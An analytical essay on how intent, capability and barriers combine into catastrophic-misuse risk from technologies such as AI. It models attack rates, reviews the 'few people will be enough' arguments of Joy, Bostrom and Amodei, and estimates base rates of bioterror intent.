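# Easier Means of Harm and Rare Malicious Actors: How to Weigh the Risk

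## How intent, capability and barriers combine into a threat

A technology that is useful to many people can also make it easier for a few of them to do harm. It may reduce the skill, money or time that a harmful act takes for anyone with access to the technology. Yet hardly anyone seems to want to commit the worst acts, those that could kill thousands or millions of people. Analysts of terrorism, crime and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what follows when both are true. Some expect that the rare person who wants to use these easier means will eventually get them. Others doubt that lack of skill was ever what held people back.

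Fraud, which means dishonestly deceiving someone for gain or to cause them a loss, lies at one end of the range. Many people are willing to commit it, and most incidents do limited damage. The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.5 million incidents in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, out of 9.7 million crimes of the kinds its headline figure covers. Its detailed figures for the year to March 2025 show that, where victims lost money, 70% lost less than £250 and 1% lost £10,000 or more. The Home Office put the total cost of fraud at £14.4 billion for the year to March 2024. Losses per case look larger in American figures. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, which summarizes the FBI's annual numbers, gives about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud and more than $17.7 billion in losses, or some $39,000 per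 complaint. People probably report large losses more readily than small ones, which would put this average well above the typical loss. Even the worst fraud can take no more from a victim than that person owns or can borrow.

A deliberate epidemic is at the other end. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, counts an outbreak of a transmissible disease as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths (deaths above what past trends would predict) within three years. An epidemic can kill far more people than that. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide for 2020 to 2023, the years of COVID-19.

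Attacks with biological agents of any kind are very rare. *From pandemics to preparedness* (2025) reports 33 such terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses a different count of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, and many entries in such records are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States were deadly, killing five people. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the letters could not have started an epidemic.

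### Intent and capability

A threat actor is a person or group that might deliberately cause harm. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that such an actor poses a threat only if it has both intent and capability. Intent is the will to cause a given kind of harm, strong enough to lead to an attempt. For an epidemic, Righetti sets the threshold at roughly a month of real effort towards the goal, which excludes people who only fantasise or make threats. Capability is the skill, money, time and materials that an attempt needs to succeed. In this sense, neither a virologist with no wish to kill nor someone who wants to kill but could not do the work is a threat.

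Capability and intent often don't occur in the same person. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), a journalist's survey of expert opinion published by Transformer, reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year. Yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills to use such a weapon don't necessarily want to. That seems right, but the rarity of attacks fits more than one explanation. Perhaps a lack of skill was never what kept attacks rare, or perhaps people who have spent a decade in training and have careers to lose are an unusual group whose restraint is a poor guide to everyone else's.

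Some evidence suggests that intent and capability vary together across kinds of actor. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* (2023) contrasts large, concentrated groups, which have had both the intent and the means for very harmful attacks, with scattered individuals and cells. The scattered actors may have better access to targets, but they have less capability and less commitment to inflicting great harm. A tool could make them more capable without necessarily making them more committed.

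### The barriers

A barrier is anything that makes a harmful act harder, such as the skill, time, materials or money it requires, or the risk of detection. These barriers are worth considering separately because a tool may lower one without changing the others.

Money does not reliably buy skill, and a well-funded group with strong intent can still fall far short of its aim. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The cult failed several times to produce biological agents and turned to a chemical one.

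Time is an easily overlooked barrier, because many would-be attackers give up before they finish. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month of effort, about 32% would still be trying after three months, 16% after six, 8% after a year and 4% after two years. The estimate draws on past terrorist plots, mostly with guns and explosives, and on a survey of experts and forecasters, so it is at best a rough guide to what people would do in biology. Taken at face value, it means that if a tool cut a two-year project to three months, eight times as many would-be attackers would persist to the end, even if the tool taught them nothing they could not have learned eventually.

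Materials are a more physical barrier. Suppliers can refuse an order or ask who the customer is, and advice alone does not provide a controlled substance. Detection is another barrier, and it depends on other people noticing the plot. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots*, a review of terrorist cases, found that law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots. The review therefore treats technical skill and evasion of the police as separate channels through which AI could raise the risk. AI could weaken detection indirectly, because plotters who get help from it have less need to contact other people, and such contacts are one way plots are discovered.

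Several barriers to fraud can fall at once. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes many tools for making fake images, audio and text as free or cheap, usable without technical expertise, and open to anonymous use. Such tools can lower the cost, the skill required and the risk of detection, and most frauds need no special materials. For a biological attack, better instructions might remove part of the skill barrier, but the attacker would still need materials and months of work, and would still risk arrest.

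A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attempt must clear three hurdles, and that a given attacker has a 10% chance of mastering the skills, a 50% chance of getting the materials and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of success is the product:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

A tool that raises the chance of having the skills from 10% to 50% multiplies the chance of success by five, to 12.5%. Even a tool that made the skills certain could not raise the chance of success above 25%, because the other two hurdles would remain. But a second tool that removed the materials hurdle would double the chance of success reached with the first. The experts Righetti interviewed described biological defences in much the same way, saying that no single step blocks every attempt and that removing any one step would not make success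 certain.

Real barriers are not fully independent, so the product can overstate or understate the risk. A tool that saves time also helps a project avoid detection, because the police have less time to find it. But a novice who asks suppliers clumsy questions may attract attention that a trained scientist would not.

### The basic formula

The pieces fit together in one line:

**attacks per year = people able to attempt × yearly rate of intent among them × chance of success**

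"Attacks" here means successful ones. Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of attempts. Some barriers limit who can make a serious attempt, and others affect whether the attempt succeeds, so an analyst has to assign each barrier to only one term to avoid counting it twice.

The middle term is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a given population over a given time. For example, police in England and Wales recorded 512 homicides in the year to June 2026. The Office for National Statistics puts this at 8.3 per million people, compared with 8.4 the year before. A rate this stable is a fair guide to the next year's. Nobody has a similarly reliable figure for how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti rates the public evidence on this as low and notes that experts disagree.

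Suppose, for illustration, that one million people are able to attempt some very harmful act, one in a million of them forms the intent in any year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. On average, there would be one attempt a year and one successful attack a decade. Now suppose a new tool raises the number of people able to attempt the act to ten million.

| Case | People able to attempt | Attempts a year | Successful attacks a year |
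|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| After, newcomers share the old rate of intent | 10 million | 10 | 1.0 |
| After, newcomers have a tenth of that rate | 10 million | 1.9 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the original million people still produce one attempt a year, and the nine million newcomers, each with a one in ten million chance of making an attempt in a year, add 0.9. The danger therefore nearly doubles, whereas it grows tenfold in the other case where the able population is ten times larger.

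If the able population grows by a factor *k*, and the newcomers have *r* times the intent and *q* times the chance of success of the original group, the number of successful attacks grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*rq*. With *k* = 10, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 1, that factor is 1.9. If the newcomers have only a fifth of the original group's chance of success, it falls to 1.18. But *r* can also exceed one. If long training had been filtering out the people most inclined to violence, newcomers might have five times the original group's rate of intent, and with *q* = 1 successful attacks would increase 46-fold.

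The figure of a tenth matches Righetti's baseline, in which about 0.3 in a million laboratory-trained biology PhDs would try to make a virus for harm in a given year, against 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. He then imagines an AI system that coaches people in both the laboratory work and the planning. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone actor (one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from an organisation or a state) rises only about sevenfold. The gap between the two increases would be wider if he did not also assume that intent doubles among the less trained. These are one researcher's judgements with very wide margins, but they illustrate how dilution affects a real estimate.

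The assumption about rising intent points to a weakness in the formula, which treats its three terms as independent even though difficulty also discourages people from trying. Righetti reports that the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically hard and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. RAND's 2005 monograph makes the similar point that terrorists in general adapt to whatever affects their chance of success. An easier act may therefore attract people who would earlier have chosen another weapon or none, and past rates of intent would then underestimate future ones.

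A model of fraud needs one more term, because a single fraudster can approach thousands of victims. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI could increase the number of actors by making attacks more rewarding, and the number of attempts by making attacks faster. The paper then multiplies these two numbers by the chance of success and the damage from each success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same multiplicative structure for cyberattacks, and calculates the risk from each pathway separately before adding up the results. Calculating separately is safer when groups differ, as the newcomers and experienced actors do in the example above.

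Multiplying a count of attacks by their damage gives expected harm, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A million certain losses of £100 a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing £10 billion both have an expected harm of £100 million a year, though few people would regard them as the same problem. RAND calculates this as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that an attack occurs, vulnerability is the probability that it then does damage, and consequence is the expected damage if it does.

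These numbers mean little without a threat model, an explicit account of who attacks, what they target, what means they use, and which steps must succeed. Murray and colleagues found that standard lists of actors, targets and methods in computer crime yield 560 combinations, which they narrowed by asking which had happened before and which were plausible. Righetti confines his estimate to lone actors and epidemic disease. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able today, so a new tool could improve their chances the most. States and well-funded groups would need their own models, with far fewer actors and much higher chances of success.

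Showing that a technology can help with a harmful task therefore does not show how large the threat is. Murray and colleagues criticize AI companies' safety frameworks on this point, because the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. They argue that capability is only the source of the risk.

The formula leaves three questions open. The first is who the newcomers are, since the same tenfold growth in the number of capable people produced either 0.19 or 1.0 attacks a year, depending on what the newcomers wanted. The second is how much the tool adds to the help people could already get, and which barrier it helps them overcome. Batalis told Transformer that because there have been so few biological attacks, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people. The third is how large the worst outcomes are. RAND's monograph warns that an average can misrepresent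 the risk of rare and extreme events, and that estimates of the extremes depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

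## The argument that a few people will be enough

Several prominent writers have argued that the danger could be enormous even if malicious intent is extremely rare. They reason that once a technology puts mass killing within reach of millions of people, at least one of them will want to use it, and a single success may be enough for a catastrophe. The argument has stayed much the same since 2000, although the technologies have changed.

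Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a Wired magazine essay about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large undertakings. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, their products could also copy themselves after release.

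Joy recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, creates a plague in revenge. He added that people were lucky Theodore Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs during a 17-year campaign. In Joy's view, Kaczynski's field limited the death toll more than any restraint did. Joy did not estimate how many such people exist or how often one would act. The odds he quoted, such as the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30% for human extinction, covered all dangers together.

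In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees concludes that civilisation has no better than an even chance of surviving the century (quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Scientists*). He also guessed that by 2020 an act of bioterror or a biological accident would kill a million people. Rees told the journalist Stefania Maurizi that new technologies could give individuals power that only nation states had once held.

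In 2017, Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 on that guess. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if one incident of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, caused a million casualties within six months. After COVID-19 arrived, they could not tell who had won, because a laboratory origin would have counted for Rees. Pinker writes in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they let a question on the forecasting site Metaculus decide. Pinker won, though he accepted that this did not settle where the virus came from. A win for Rees because of a laboratory leak would have been weak evidence about malicious people, since a leak doesn't require anyone who wants to kill.

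### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the worry in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

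A government that learned of this could try to ban nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities, and the survivors would abandon the rest and live under strict surveillance. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Nobody in 1933 knew whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make, so Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they turned out to be hard.

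His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

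The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. There is also no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people are willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual".

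Bostrom infers from the variety of human beings that some people would destroy a city if they could. For any action, however immoral or self-defeating, he expects some fraction of people to choose it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no evidence for the figure, and it counts the people who would act if they could, not the number who would act in any one year.

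A weapon that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. So a few people can be enough either because one group does all the damage or because several hundred people who have never met each destroy a city.

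Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe went further in a 2021 essay, arguing that if a means of mass killing were "sufficiently easy" to use, civilisation's ruin would be "virtually certain" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). If "sufficiently easy" means easy enough that somebody would succeed, the claim is close to true by definition, and the question is whether any technology will ever be that easy to use. In his paper, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

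### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy and suggests why such disasters have been so rare. He suspects that people with the ability to cause one are less likely than average to have the motive. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. People who want to kill strangers usually lack the skill or patience for anything so difficult.

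Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern. A system that can coach anyone through a complicated process over weeks or months would give the "disturbed loner" the skills of a PhD virologist without changing the loner's motives. If many such people had an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

Suppose, for illustration, that of eight billion people, one in a thousand has the ability and one in a million has the motive. If the two were unrelated, eight people would have both. If people with the ability were only a tenth as likely as the general population to have the motive, the expected number would fall to 0.8. Now suppose that a tool gives everyone the ability. The number with both rises ten-thousandfold, to 8,000, although nobody has become more malicious. A negative correlation between ability and motive therefore makes the past safer, but it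 also makes the spread of ability more dangerous and the past a worse guide to the future.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict this picture. Amodei replies that if an attack requires great ability, those who succeed must be very capable, whatever the pattern in the wider population. This is a fair point about selection, but it also means that we cannot learn much from successful attackers about how motive and ability are related in everyone else.

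His examples of people who had both are Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei attributes this to a lack of ability. That is plausible for Aum, which by his account tried to produce Ebola as well as anthrax. But he cites no evidence that Kaczynski or Ivins ever wanted to start an epidemic, so their cases do little to show that a lack of ability stopped them.

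### Five premises

Joy, Bostrom and Amodei word the argument differently, but it can be reduced to five claims:

1. Some people want to cause mass death.
2. Lack of capability is what stops them.
3. Technology is removing that obstacle.
4. Defences will not keep up.
5. One success would be catastrophic.

Hardly anyone would deny that some people want mass death. Bostrom points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. But the argument also requires that some of these people can get the tool and are determined enough to do whatever work remains once it has made the job easier.

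The claim that only incapacity stops them is much more doubtful. For it to be true, people who now kill a few, or nobody, would have to choose a far deadlier method if they had one. Amodei says the best objection to his view is that they might not, though he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, does not fit the military fantasies of many violent men, and could take months of patient work even with an AI's help. He also notes that styles of murder come and go like fads. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, but no change in technology explains the shift. If fashion influences how people kill that much, capability matters less.

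Amodei answers that this would be flimsy protection. Motives can change for any reason, and ideologically driven terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, do work patiently over long periods. Advances in biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would attract attackers with a different motive. These points show that the protection could fail, but not how likely it is to fail in any given year.

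Technology removes the obstacle only if it lowers every barrier that would still stop an attempt, and scarce knowledge is only one of them. Joy expected knowledge to be enough. About 25 years later, Amodei wrote that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise, even though materials have become much easier to get. The obstacle may be shrinking, but more slowly than one would expect from Joy's essay. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is moving the world towards anything like easy nukes.

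Whether defences keep up probably depends on the field. Amodei is pessimistic about biology because a disease spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a huge scale. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks investment might let defenders match attackers. Joy distrusted all technological shields and expected their side effects to be at least as dangerous as the threat. The premise that defences will lag does not have to hold forever, since even a temporary gap would expose the world, but the length of the gap then matters a great deal.

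The last claim, that one success would be catastrophic, means different things to different writers. Amodei has in mind an attack that could kill millions, while Bostrom's threshold is more than a billion deaths. In the easy nukes story, no single success is enough, because destroying one city would not destroy civilisation. Bostrom therefore assumes that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, and that the first explosion would give other people the idea. That version works only if there are many more willing people, or if society cannot stop the second attack after seeing the first.

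A critic can easily grant that some people want mass death and that one success could be catastrophic. They can also accept that technology is making the work easier and still reject the conclusion, because they think people with such wishes wouldn't choose this method or that defences will improve in time. Even someone who accepts all five claims can think the risk is small over any period that matters, because knowing that some people want mass death doesn't establish how often anyone will attempt it.

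### How soon is "sooner or later"?

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophic attack in any one year, and suppose that *p* never changes and that what happens in one year has no influence on the next. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *T* years is that number multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

**1 − (1 − p)^T**

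| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% | about 690 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% | about 69 |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | about 7 |

"Sooner or later" is true in every row, because any constant chance above zero approaches certainty over enough time. But the time needed to reach even odds ranges from nearly seven thousand years in the first row to seven years in the last. The strength of the argument therefore depends almost entirely on the value of *p*, which the argument leaves unspecified.

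Statements by Rees, Amodei and Bostrom suggest roughly what yearly chances they have in mind. Rees's even odds for the century come to about 0.7% a year, with accidents included. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but he sees "a serious risk" of a major one over a few years. If that meant 10% over five years, *p* would be about 2%. Bostrom writes that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if a doomsday germ were moderately easy to make. Again taking "a few" as five, that implies a yearly chance of at least 13%. This figure applies only to a world where such a germ exists, so it is not a forecast for ours.

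No small group has killed a million people in the 26 years since Joy's essay. If the chance of this happening had been 1 in 10 every year, the probability of going 26 years without it would have been about 6%. At 1 in 100 it would have been 77%, and at 1 in 1,000 it would have been 97%. The record is therefore evidence against the highest rate but barely helps to distinguish between the other two. It is also a limited guide to future risk if, as Amodei expects, the rate rises because of tools that did not exist for most of those years.

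This is one reason to doubt that *p* is constant. If it began at 1 in 1,000 and doubled every decade, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be 27% instead of 5%. If it began at 1 in 100 and halved every decade, perhaps because vaccines and detection improved, the total chance would level off at about 18%, and "sooner or later" would be false. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says that a vulnerability can close once protective technology arrives. If the chance stayed at 1% until protection arrived after 20 years, the total risk would also be 18%.

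The assumption that each person's chance of success is independent is just as questionable. Bostrom observes in a note that when many actors each have some independent chance of doing something, the chance that at least one does it approaches 100% as their number grows. If 8,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 99.97%. But would-be attackers may all face the same obstacle. If there is an even chance that no amateur could ever make the method work, the chance that any amateur succeeds cannot exceed 50%, however many try.

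The same problem affects the yearly calculation. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the chance over 50 years is 32%, compared with 39% if *p* were known to be 1%. Attempts can also influence one another. A failed plot may alert the police and suppliers, which makes the next one harder, while a famous attack may inspire imitators. Imitation matters most in the easy nukes version, where the damage depends on how many people follow the first attacker.

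The size of *p* also determines how much it would help if fewer people wanted to kill. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Since nobody knows how destructive the next technology would be, he treats the number of willing people needed for devastation as equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude across a wide range. Halving the residual shifts it by about a third of an order of magnitude. If the range covers three orders of magnitude, that removes about a tenth of the risk, and if it covers six, about a twentieth.

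Under the formula, having fewer willing people lowers the risk by a much larger proportion when attacks are rare. If halving their number halves the yearly chance of an attack, then going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 nearly halves the risk over 50 years, from 4.9% to 2.5%. Starting from 1 in 10, the same halving only cuts it from 99.5% to 92%. Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives thus makes most sense if there are so many willing and able attackers that an attack would still be likely with half as many.

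### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require two things that no society now has. The first is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. His example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to make every state take part, because a plague released in one country that refused would endanger all the rest. He doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning before building such a system, since it would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

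The main objection to such surveillance and world government is that they could themselves cause a catastrophe. A government with the power to stop any plot can also suppress any opposition, and a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. Harsh surveillance might also turn some people against society, enlarging the group it was meant to contain. Hanson warned about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Amodei, who shares much of Bostrom's fear, writes that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. He prefers safeguards on AI models, laws that require companies to disclose risks, and better defences against disease. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, but he admitted that verifying this would also reduce privacy and freedom.

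Bostrom concedes most of this. He lists despotism and enforced conformity among the dangers, and says that even a surveillance system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He doesn't judge in the paper whether the remedy would be worth it overall, and he suggests that anyone who wanted to act might start with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of key materials. He also says that the case for the drastic measures is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, so the missing rate matters for policy too. A 39% chance of devastation within 50 years might justify intrusions that a 0.5% chance would not, especially if the preventive system itself carried a yearly risk of tyranny.

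## How rare the wish to kill on a large scale is, and who has it

How soon someone kills on a large scale depends partly on how often people try. The public record contains hardly any attempts to start an epidemic, so anyone estimating their frequency has to start from more common events, such as attempts to get other weapons or plots to kill presidents, and judge how similar the cases are.

The number also depends on how strong a wish has to be to count. Righetti distinguishes people who would tell a survey that a pandemic would be a good thing, people who would press a button to cause one, and people who would take real steps towards it unprompted. He counts only the last group in his rate of intent. Bostrom's guess of more than one person in a million covered people who would destroy a city if they could, which is closer to pressing a button. Both estimates could be right. If one person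 in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would press the button, and one in a thousand of them began serious work each year, there would be eight attempts a year, or one for every billion people alive.

### Four ways to estimate the rate

The closest evidence comes from people who sought unconventional weapons, meaning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. Righetti uses a database that lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents, leaving out toxins, between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education he could trace had been to university. He sets them against some 21 million science and engineering graduates over 30 years:

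13 × 0.5 ÷ (21 million × 30) ≈ 0.01 per million people a year

This figure may be too high, because perhaps few of these people wanted an epidemic. Rose Hadshar reviewed organisations that had sought unconventional weapons and judged which would have chosen a pandemic agent if they could. She estimated about 2.5 relevant cases between 1970 and 2024, or about 0.002 per million. The first figure may also be too low, because the database contains only three plots that ended at an early stage, so it may be missing others. Righetti thinks the unsuitable cases and the missing ones roughly cancel out, but nobody has measured either, and they would do so only by chance.

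His comparison with other violence produces a higher figure, about 0.1 per million, but this seems to be a mistake. Wikipedia lists 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War. In his main text, Righetti gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year). In his appendix, he assumes an average of 175 million adults and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years. The 32 plots therefore come to about 0.0023 per million, roughly a fortieth of the figure in the main text.

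Righetti believes that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, public mass shootings alone, or attempted murder-suicide by commercial pilots. The United States had 845 mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, or about 0.08 per million adults a year. Of these, 158 were in public, or about 0.015 per million adults a year. Six commercial pilots attempted murder-suicide in flight between 1970 and 2024, or about 0.3 per million pilots a year. Righetti's definition of intent requires a month of work, whereas a pilot can act within minutes. But his rate is also meant to include people who started and gave up, while the shooting figures include only completed attacks.

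Righetti starts instead from beliefs, estimating how many Americans hold views that could, in an extreme form, justify starting an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or the belief that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Good polls on this don't exist, so he compares the sizes of online forums with those of mainstream movements and estimates about 450,000 people, or 0.2% of adults. He assumes that 2% to 8% of them support violence, with some allowance for these views being more extreme than most, and that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those supporters acts on it each year.

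That last range comes from other movements. He estimates that about 185,000 Americans would defend suicide bombing in the name of Islam, and that about 29 a year, or roughly one in 6,000, joined foreign jihadist organisations. Finally, he assumes that 10% to 50% of the violent believers would choose a pandemic. The median result is one attempt every ten years among 210 million people, or about 0.0005 per million a year. He thinks this method is more likely to underestimate the rate than to overestimate it, because it leaves out killers who have no ideology. The 10% to 50% assumption looks high, though, given how seldom violent people of any persuasion have tried to use disease.

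The survey gave by far the highest numbers. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting) estimated what share of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. Their answers imply about one in 100,000 for biology PhDs and one in ten million for non-experts. Two respondents answered around one in a thousand. Righetti finds that absurd and suspects that some people misread the question. His model includes about 150,000 laboratory-trained PhDs, so a rate of one in 100,000 would mean three attempts every two years from them alone. If that rate had held over the past generation, governments would have had to miss, or keep quiet about, dozens of such projects.

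| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get unconventional weapons | about 0.01, or 0.002 on Hadshar's count | Unclear, since unsuitable and missing cases pull in opposite directions |
| Plots against American presidents | 0.1 in the main text, about 0.0025 in the appendix | Too high in the main text; otherwise unclear |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Probably too low |
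| Survey, non-experts | about 0.1 | Probably too high |
| Survey, biology PhDs | about 10 | Probably too high |

In his main text, Righetti estimates 0.03 per million for science graduates, 0.3 for biology PhDs and 0.01 for other people, with margins of about tenfold or more. He doesn't explain how he weighed the evidence, but 0.03 is close to the geometric mean of his first two estimates, 0.01 and 0.1. With the corrected figure for assassination plots, that mean would be 0.005. His appendix ends with a lower estimate still, one in a billion per person a year, or 0.001 per million.

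Among 20 million science graduates, a rate of 0.03 per million people per year means one attempt about every 20 months, and a rate of 0.001 means one every 50 years. Most attempts would fail at either rate, but expected deaths are proportional to the rate, so the higher rate implies thirty times as many. The lower rate seems to fit his own evidence better, because 0.03 is twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, which he thinks are much more common than epidemic terrorism. The higher rate could still be right if the public record misses most attempts.

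### Unrecorded plots and waves of imitation

The public count may well miss most cases. Local police in the United States have no duty to report ideological crimes that they stop, and agencies sometimes prefer to keep a case quiet. People who abandon a project after six weeks usually leave no trace. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin. Public sources list about eight incidents in the country this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year really intend to use it, which is over 30 times as many. An adjustment of that size would bring 0.001 per million back up to 0.03. Applying it directly would be rash, since it rests on a few people's opinions about a far less ambitious kind of crime, but it shows how little the public count constrains the estimate. Government agencies may be able to make a better estimate, because they can see files that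 outsiders can't.

The rate also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no ties to any group carried out about half of them. Some studies find that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of the same. An average over 30 years hides such waves. At a rate of 0.01 attempts per million people a year, 20 million people would make one attempt every five years. If imitation raised the rate tenfold for three years, they would make six attempts in that time. Publicity alone doesn't always start a wave. COVID-19 showed everyone what a virus can do, but it doesn't seem to have increased al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons.

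### Why most attackers stop short

Terrorism researchers have long argued that most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible. Brian Jenkins wrote in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975) that terrorists get their power from fear and publicity, and that few are interested in destruction for its own sake. His best-known line is that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (quoted by Judith Miller in *Catastrophe Update*). In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), Jenkins added that mass casualties could alienate the population whose support a group needs. He therefore expected nuclear hoaxes and minor incidents before any use of a bomb.

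Terrorists could have killed more people with the weapons they already had, but Jenkins thought they mostly chose not to. If so, deadlier weapons would raise the number of deaths less than one might fear.

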